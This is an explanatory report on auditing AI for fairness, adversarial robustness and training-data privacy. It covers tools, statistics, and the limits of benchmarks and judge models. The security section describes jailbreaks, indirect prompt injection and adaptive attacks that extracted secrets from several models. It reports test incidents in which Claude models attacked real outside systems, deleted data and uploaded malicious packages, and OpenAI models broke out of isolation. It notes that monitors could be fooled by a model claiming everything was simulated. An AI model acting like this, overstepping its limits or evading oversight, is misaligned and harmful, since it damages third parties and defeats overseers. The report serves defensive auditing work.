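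OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a 2024 study that covered 66 tasks, six models, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that ethnic bias appeared in 0.1% to 1% of responses. In one example, where users wrote only "44:4", an early version of ChatGPT gave a user named Melissa an answer about the Bible and infants, and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. A later model, o1-mini, divided 44 by 4 for both.

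For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI used more than 600 prompts and compared only male and female names. It chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o-mini. Because it judged them ten times harder than ordinary use, it divided the result by ten. The published score depends on that factor, which may differ between models. Prompts that exposed GPT-4o-mini's stereotypes may also miss new stereotypes in later models.

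Outsiders can run a similar comparison with LangFair, an open-source Python library that Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues developed at the US healthcare company CVS Health (*LangFair*, 2025). The user supplies prompts from the intended application. The library checks whether they mention a protected attribute, makes paired versions by swapping words such as "he" and "she", and collects the model's answers. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) gives an example with 25 answers per prompt, which helps to separate real differences from random variation. The library then measures toxicity, stereotypes and differences in sentiment. Comparing sentiment can miss differences that matter to the user, because advice to ask for $80,000 may be as positive in tone as advice to ask for $90,000.

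Names are only one way to signal a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four: a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with users from the group, and, for race only, dialect. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open-weight models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, two signals for race gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and another white users. The same was true of gender.

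An auditor who relied on a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures are not error rates, because the majority could be wrong. The differences between groups could also be small. When dialect was the signal, one model's average outcomes for Black users ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for white users, depending on the task.

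Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of the Black users with an explicit label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a typically Black name, depending on the list of names. A paired name test may therefore find no gap because the model didn't connect the name with a group. The study allowed only yes-or-no or numerical answers, so it doesn't show how tone or explanations vary, and it covered only US users.

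### Errors from a model acting as judge

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so a second model, called the judge, often scores them. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) warns that the judge may share the stereotypes it is meant to detect, and treats the judge's scores as rough indicators. A judge can also favor whichever answer it reads first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, notes that this problem can affect comparisons by language models in general.

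OpenAI reports that GPT-4o, the judge in its test, gave ratings consistent with human ones. But when harmful differences are rare, most of those a judge flags can be false alarms, even if it usually agrees with people.

An auditor can reduce these errors by showing the judge each pair in both orders and having people check samples of both the flagged and unflagged pairs. The auditor should also use the same judge from one audit to the next, because a new judge could change the results even if the target model hasn't changed.

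### Do benchmark scores predict unfair treatment?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether common benchmarks identify the model that is least biased in realistic use. They gave seven models three artificial tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation, such as working out whether "he" refers to a physician or a secretary. They then had the same models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Choosing the least biased model by its benchmark score worked no better than picking one at random. Bias in one writing task was also a poor guide to bias in another, so replacing the benchmark with a single realistic task wouldn't solve the problem.

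Lum and colleagues studied only one kind of bias, in models that are now old, but later work has found similar results. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found negligible bias in models' answers to benchmark questions and the most bias in their advice on salary negotiations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites earlier work that examined hundreds of trained models and found no reliable link between the associations in a model and its bias in applications.

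Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same CV under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models usually described a fairness or bias test. They had ranked all four applicants equally every time. They also ranked applicants equally when the CVs differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. Either way, such a test can't show how a model would rank applicants who also differ in other ways.

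A stereotyped answer on BBQ is still evidence of a fault, because the model had a correct option and didn't choose it. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model treats people fairly in other settings. Newer test sets are designed to be closer to real use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) generates realistic open-ended questions, and *HALF* (2025) combines 12 datasets into one score that gives more weight to uses where bias does more harm. Good results in some uses can still offset a serious failure in another, so the single score may not reveal it.

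### Languages other than English

Most of these tests are in English and use American names. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on four bias benchmarks translated into Chinese. The language changed the size of the bias but never its direction. The kinds of bias that changed, and whether they grew or shrank, varied by model, so an auditor couldn't correct an English score by a fixed amount.

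Translating a fairness test also doesn't add the groups that matter locally, such as castes in India. *Can AI Judge You?* describes mixed evidence on caste bias there. One study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

A model can also be unfair to speakers of a language by working badly in it. Victor Ojewale's 2025 workshop paper, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, describes functional tests in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. A functional test replaces fixed questions with templates. A template might ask how much fruit someone has after buying some red apples and some green ones. Changing the numbers changes the correct answer, which a program calculates, but changing the person's name or the colours should make no difference.

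*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives full results for six open-weight models. Their accuracy in mathematics ranged from 49% to 87% in English, from 15% to 72% in Hindi and from 4% to 14% in Yoruba. Fixed question sets could hide such gaps even between widely spoken languages. For Aya Expanse, which is marketed as multilingual, the average gap between its best and worst results in English, French and Spanish was 6 percentage points on fixed tests and 26 on the functional test of instruction-following. In mathematics, though, the functional test sometimes showed a smaller gap than the fixed one.

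These tests measure ability, not whether a model favours one group of Yoruba speakers over another. Native speakers checked the machine translations, but some errors may remain. Newer or proprietary models may do much better.

### What a result supports

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning switched off and one fixed English prompt, advanced applicants with distinctively Black and white names for entry-level US jobs at rates that probably differ by less than half a percentage point. This result provides no evidence about Asian applicants, salary estimates or applications in Spanish. An employer who adds a description of its company culture to the prompt should run the test again, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps when they made that kind of change. A new model version also needs its own test, even if it is from the same developer.

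## Can security tools show that a model withstands attack?

Adversarial testing can take several forms because models can be attacked in different ways. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* names four threats. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to change the model's output. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to influence how the trained model behaves. In extraction, the attacker steals a model by querying it and learning from the answers. In inference, the attacker tries to recover information about the training data, which is mainly a matter for privacy tools.

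Two more kinds of attack target language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

### Which tools test for which attacks

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM started, has code for all four threats on IBM's list. For language models, the best-known scanners are garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. The table includes five other open-source tools.

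| Tool | System under test | What the auditor can run |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Classifiers and other models | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks |
| Foolbox | Image classifiers | Evasion attacks, including searches for the smallest change that works |
| AutoAttack | Image classifiers | Four evasion attacks with fixed settings |
| garak | Language models and applications | More than 190 "probes" for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and other faults |
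| PyRIT | Language models and applications | Automated scans, conversations that adapt to the replies, and tests led by a person |
| Inspect | Language models and agents | Tests that the auditor writes or imports |
| AgentDojo | Agents | Prompt injection through the data an agent reads |
| Dioptra | Mainly classifiers | Repeatable experiments with different models, attacks and defences |

A badly tuned attack makes a weak model look strong. AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four attacks that need no tuning and counting an image as a failure if any of them works. ART includes AutoAttack. Inspect (from the UK AI Security Institute) and Dioptra (from NIST, the US standards agency) are platforms for running tests, so their results depend on the attacks and scoring rules that the auditor picks.

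AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as handling email or paying bills in simulated accounts, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data the agent reads. It measures how often the agent obeys the attacker and how often it still finishes the user's task. An auditor needs both figures because an agent that refused to read anything would resist these attacks but fail at the user's tasks.

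In early December 2026, garak was at version 0.18.0 and PyRIT at 1.2.1. ART has moved more slowly. Its newest version in June 2026 was 1.20.1, released in July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Security has mostly stayed in separate tools like these. In *FAT Forensics*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019) set out to build a single toolbox for fairness, accountability and transparency, treating security as part of accountability. The toolbox's first release had no attacks, only simpler checks such as whether a case resembled the training data.

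### How to read a scanner's score

Since a model's answers vary, garak requests five for each prompt by default. Detectors then check the answers for the fault being tested, usually with a classifier or a list of keywords. A pass means the detector found nothing, but it can miss a harmful answer.

Garak's developers say in its *FAQ* that its results don't have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on one probe is better than a lower one, but scores from different probes have no common scale. A model can also pass a probe because it isn't capable enough to follow the attack. In an example on the project's page, ChatGPT was vulnerable to more kinds of encoded instruction than an older GPT-3 model, presumably because it was better at decoding them. Both models are out of date, but an auditor comparing a small current model with a large one could run into the same problem.

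garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how the tool also produces an overall grade from 1 to 5. Each test gets one grade for the model's pass rate and another for how that result compares with those of a set of reference models. The tool uses the lower grade, so a model can't earn a good grade just because other models are worse. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades within each of the top two tiers of tests, and gives the first tier twice the weight of the second.

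The harmonic mean penalises low grades more than an ordinary average does, but not by much when there are many tests. If 99 tests in a tier get a 5 and one gets a 1, the result is

$$\frac{100}{99/5 + 1/1} \approx 4.8$$

An attacker needs only the one test that the model failed. An auditor should read the individual results before the grade.

SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft likewise describes its own tool, PyRIT, as "not a replacement for manual red teaming". Microsoft recommends it for tedious work and for finding areas that a specialist should explore.

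### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a model that withstands an attack may still have weaknesses that this particular search didn't find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences proposed for image classifiers.

For a classifier f and an image x that it gets right, an evasion attack searches for a change δ such that

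$$\|\delta\| \le r \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$$

where r is the largest change the test allows. Suppose that a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack then changes its answer on 300 of those. Its accuracy under attack is at most 60%. A better attack might bring the figure down to 20%, but no attack can raise it, so the result of an attack tool is always an upper limit.

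How tight the limit is depends on the auditor's access. With white-box access, an attack can calculate which change to each pixel would do the most damage. With black-box access, it has to work this out from the model's outputs, which takes many queries. ART includes attacks of both kinds. A failed black-box attack is weaker evidence that the model is robust if a real attacker could get the weights.

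Both *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that passed fixed tests often failed against attacks fitted to them. The second paper used AgentDojo, whose built-in attacks are fixed templates that take no account of the defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the most successful built-in attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful fitted attack. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did very well against the built-in attacks let fitted ones through up to half the time.

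These models are small, and the gap may differ on larger ones. An AgentDojo score based only on the built-in attacks is still likely to be too favourable. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated attacks are also less reliable on language models than on image classifiers, so surviving one doesn't establish robustness. Few tests of agents that browse the web have used attacks fitted to the defence, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes those tests as limited in scope. An audit report should therefore state whether the attacker could observe the defence and how many attempts it had.

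### No failures in 1,000 trials

A long run of passes does establish something if the inputs are a random sample. Suppose that a model passes all of 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. At a million messages a day, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures.

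The trials have to be independent. With garak's default of five answers per prompt, 1,000 answers come from only 200 prompts. If the model answers each prompt nearly the same way every time, the auditor effectively has 200 trials, and the limit is about 1.5%.

The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for failures. If one input in a million makes the model fail, 1,000 random trials will miss all such inputs 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who learns from each response doesn't have to rely on chance to find one.

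*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all leaked every secret. The only defence that did not fail was a filter outside the model, which checked each response before the user could see it and prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

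A rate of three in 15,000, or 0.02%, would mean little here because the attacks weren't a random sample. The result is better evidence than 15,000 random prompts would be, because the attacker was adapting, but it covers only one attacker. It also may not carry over to other kinds of harm, because a filter can look for a secret that the developer knows in advance, while dangerous advice has no fixed wording to look for.

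### A guarantee against small changes

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer, whether or not anyone has thought of the attack. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

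where σ sets the amount of noise. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ as long as the size of δ is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

The size of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

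The proof looks for the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. An attacker who changes the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. With two classes, the worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. The probability of the original answer then falls to

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\bigr)$$

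This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone, because for any larger change, some classifier consistent with those probabilities gives a different answer.

For a neural network, the auditor can't calculate p_A exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. By the earlier calculation for 1,000 trials, if all 1,000 copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and with noise of 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.37. Random trials are enough here because the tester controls the noise and the theorem covers every change an attacker could make within the radius.

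Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls even without an attack. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues improved on these results, reaching 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using a second model to remove the noise before classification.

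Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a model's accuracy under attack, and the accuracy measured with an attack tool is an upper limit. An auditor who measures both on the same smoothed classifier knows that the true value lies between them.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover meaning

The certified changes are small. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A sticker that changes 2,500 pixels by 100 levels each produces a change of about 20 on the same scale, far outside any radius in the table, though a person would still recognise the object behind it. Rotating a photograph slightly can also change many pixels by a large amount.

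The size of a change to a text is a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. "The bank approved the loan" and "the bank refused the loan" differ by one word but mean opposite things, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. A developer can't add noise to a word as they can to a pixel. They could add it to the vectors that represent the words inside a model, but a small distance between vectors doesn't correspond to any clear limit on what an attacker may write.

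An attacker who targets a chatbot also has no reason to make only small changes to the input. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page can write a whole new paragraph. A chatbot can refuse or comply in many ways, so there is often no single correct answer to protect. Certifying that its output stays the same would therefore not show whether the output is harmful, which is what an auditor cares about.

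### What turns a test into an audit

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues examine what a robustness audit needs besides tests. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and added a 44th, about components from outside suppliers, after two respondents pointed out that it was missing.

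The study advises auditors to start from a claim instead of from whichever test is available. A claim names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the acceptable result. For example, an auditor could replace "This classifier is robust" with "Version 2 of this classifier keeps at least 80% accuracy on photographs with this much noise". Passing a test with that much noise would support the second claim, but it wouldn't show that the classifier can handle fog or a deliberate attack.

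Several of the other requirements cover things that a test tool doesn't record by itself. Like *Audit Cards*, the study calls for reports to disclose the auditor's access, and it adds that they should say how any gaps limit the conclusion. It also calls for tests to be repeated after a significant change to the model, its data or its surroundings, and for the auditor to check whether a failure comes from the model or from the software around it. A defence counts as evidence of robustness only once tests show that it works. Owotogbe and colleagues say that existing toolkits can generate attacks and measure the results, but that an audit tool should also link each claim to the settings, system version, findings and any later retest.

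The practitioners agreed with 81% of the items they rated, and every requirement had at least 72% support. This support is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied. Of the 128 whose answers the researchers used, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Respondents also didn't have to choose between requirements, so an auditor with a small budget can't use the ratings to decide which ones to keep. Nobody has yet tried the full set in a real audit.

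### Why tests need containment

A security test can itself do damage if the model being tested is an agent. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 all took place during cybersecurity exercises from one outside partner, in which a Claude model had to find a secret on a target machine. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Preventing damage therefore depended heavily on the isolation of the test environment, which a configuration error had broken.

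The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that fifteen systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

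Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened with proper isolation. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it, but before the model starts, a tester can check for an internet connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

The errors also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026. In a later search, an automatic filter scanned about 481 million transcripts and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged, finding no other case as serious. In Anthropic's tests, the newest monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too treated the model's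 claim that everything was simulated as true.

A test can also escape without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated environment, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Isolation therefore has to withstand a capable agent that looks for a way out, and testers who need a live connection should restrict what the model can reach through it.

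Auditors have to protect their own computers too. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw that lets a malicious model file run code on the machine that loads it. The flaw is in one component of ART, in versions up to 1.20.1. Red Hat's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026) rated it high severity and, as of July, listed no fixed version. An auditor who receives a model file from a company under investigation should open it on an isolated machine that holds no other client's data.

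## Can privacy tools show how much a model reveals about its training data?

Some privacy tools limit what a model can learn about any one person during training, while others measure what a trained model reveals about its training data. Meta's Opacus and Google's TensorFlow Privacy train neural networks with differential privacy. OpenDP, a project that began at Harvard, offers differentially private components for statistics and synthetic data. ML Privacy Meter, from the National University of Singapore, runs membership inference tests on trained models.

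### What differential privacy promises one person

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only by one person's data. In the form given by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, a randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$P\bigl(M(D)\in S\bigr) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\bigl(M(D')\in S\bigr) + \delta$$

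Either dataset can be the one that includes the person, so the limit applies in both directions.

Suppose a patient fears that a clinic's model will lead an insurer to raise her premium. If the chance of this is 1% when the model is trained without her record, an ε of 1 keeps it below about 2.7% when her record is included, ignoring δ. An ε of 8 allows the chance to grow almost 3,000-fold, which gives her effectively no protection.

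ε limits how well anyone who studies the model can guess whether a person's record was in the training data. If a coin flip decides whether the record is included and δ is negligible, the guess is correct with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

| ε | Largest factor by which a probability can grow | Best possible chance of guessing the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
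| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. An algorithm that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even if ε were zero. With 50,000 records and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the chance of exposing at least one person would be 39%. The usual training method doesn't fail like this, but δ should still be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. The guarantee usually covers a single record, so for someone with ten records in the data, an ε of 1 becomes 10, which is a weaker guarantee.

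The usual method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In ordinary training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the change to the weights that would most reduce the error) and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, so that no example can have a large effect, and then adds random noise:

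$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Bigr)$$

Here w is the model's weights, B is the batch, g is an example's gradient, η sets the step size, and σ sets the amount of noise. A program called a privacy accountant calculates ε for the whole training run.

The noise makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The best accuracy was 60% with an ε of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Models trained without privacy protection reach more than 99%.

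### How membership inference works

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answer for a record. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on. But a clear photograph of a cat may have a low loss even if the model didn't train on it, and an unusual one may have a high loss even if the model did.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, deal with this by working out what to expect for each record separately. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, starts by training many "shadow models" of the same type as the target, half of them on data that includes the record. Each shadow model gives the record's correct label a probability p, which the tester converts to ln(p/(1 − p)) because these values roughly follow a normal curve. The tester fits one curve to the models that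 saw the record and another to those that didn't. If φ is the target model's value, the test computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

For example, the values might average 6 for shadow models trained with the record and 3 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A value of 6 from the target model would then be 90 times as likely if the model had trained on the record. The tester reports "member" when this ratio is above a chosen threshold. The tester can reuse one set of shadow models for every record, but Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for most of their datasets.

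They also argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge such a test. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time for each person, but only the first can expose anyone with confidence. AUROC has the same weakness, since the first attack would score close to 0.5.

A better measure is the share of members (examples in the training data) that a test identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. The table gives results for a model trained on half of CIFAR-10.

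| Test | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An early test with shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Shadow models, applied only to unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss test is right more often than chance mainly because it correctly identifies non-members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is widely regarded as the best black-box test at extremely low false-positive rates.

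### From a test result to epsilon

An auditor can turn the result of a membership test into a minimum value for ε. Let S be all the models for which the test reports "member". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of such a model when the record is in the data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability when it isn't. The definition of differential privacy then requires

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

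With a true-positive rate of 5%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9.

This doesn't allow for sampling error. Suppose the auditor trained 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the test returned "member" for 50 of the first group and one of the second. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 3.7% and the false-positive rate is at most 0.56%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 1.9. With 100,000 models in each group and the same rates, the lower bound on ε would be about 3.7.

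A proof gives an upper bound on ε because it covers every dataset, record and test. An audit gives a lower bound because it tries only some of them, and a better test might reveal more. If the proof gives 8 and the audit gives 3.5, the true value probably lies between them. The gap may exist because the test was weak or because the proof's bound is higher than necessary. For example, standard proofs for DP-SGD assume that the attacker sees every intermediate version of the model, but most companies release only the last.

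Modi and colleagues show how hard such a gap can be to interpret. They added a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual records during training, and proved that the upper bound stays the same, but audits of the filtered version gave an ε close to zero. Auditors usually plant unusual records because these are the easiest to detect, so the filter may mainly be removing the records the audit relies on. Audits using records designed to get past the filter also gave a lower ε than audits of plain DP-SGD, but Modi and colleagues accept that stronger tests might still find a leak.

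### How audits exposed false guarantees

If the lower bound from an audit is above the upper bound from a proof, there is an error in the proof, the software or the audit. In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) proposed a variant of DP-SGD and published their code. With one group of settings, the variant trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21.

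In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested that claim with a single mislabelled image of a digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it, then classified a model as having trained on the image if its loss on the image was below 2.64. This was true of 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. After a very cautious allowance for sampling error, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

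The code had divided the noise by the number of examples in a batch, which was 4,096 in these runs. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Training 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. But a test that found nothing wouldn't have confirmed the claim, because another image might have leaked more.

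An auditor who has the code can look for such errors without training thousands of models. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a program once and records the output of every step that adds noise. The tool then changes one person's data and runs the program again, replaying the recorded outputs. If anything else in the program differs between the two runs, private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether one record can affect the input to a noisy step by more than the program assumes.

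Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. In one algorithm from Synthcity, a library for synthetic data, the noise could fall to zero. Opacus used the exact number of training records in a calculation, which can reveal whether a particular person was included, though this matters mainly for small datasets. The researchers found no violations in TensorFlow Privacy or in the two OpenDP algorithms they tested. This doesn't prove that those libraries are correct, since the tool checks only the datasets and code paths that the tester tries.

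### Auditing with one training run

Steinke and colleagues' method needs only one training run, which makes it more practical because few companies would train a large model thousands of times for an auditor. The auditor prepares test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and can skip the uncertain ones. Differential privacy limits the expected share of correct guesses to e^ε/(e^ε + 1), so a share r of correct guesses implies that ε is at least ln(r/(1 − r)), again ignoring δ. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, this lower bound is 2.2, or about 2.0 after allowing for sampling error.

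With 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues reported lower bounds on epsilon of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models with proven upper bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The auditor saw every intermediate version of the model and could insert artificial gradients, which an outsider couldn't do. The results were much weaker when the auditor could plant only real images and see only the final model.

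Later methods reveal more from a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports lower bounds that reach 63% to 84% of the proven value when auditors can observe the training process. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a one-run audit that detected a faulty version of DP-SGD at every privacy level tested, while an earlier method missed the fault when the claimed ε was larger. However, *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits with black-box access remain much looser and may understate the risk.

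Some published audits overstated how much a model reveals. The auditor has to choose a threshold for reporting "member" or, in a one-run audit, how many guesses to make. Many auditors tried several options and reported the one that gave the highest ε, without adjusting the confidence level. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated audits of a system whose true privacy level was known. The lower bounds on ε should have exceeded the true value at most 5% of the time, but they did so in up to 19.4% of cases.

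They also repeated the main experiments from six earlier papers, including one by Steinke and colleagues and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). The table gives average lower bounds from these repeat runs, so its figures differ from those in the original papers.

| Audit | Proven ε | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
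| *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | 16 | 14.1 | 12.0 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Modi and colleagues had described several audits of DP-SGD as nearly tight, for example within 30% of the proven value. After the correction, three of those audits are still nearly tight at their highest settings, where the proven ε was 10, 16 or 24. At a proven ε of 1, the same three give lower bounds of only 0.04 to 0.49.

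An auditor can avoid this error by fixing the threshold in advance or choosing it on separate data. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs on separate data and discarded the models they had used to choose it.

### Why membership tests struggle with language models

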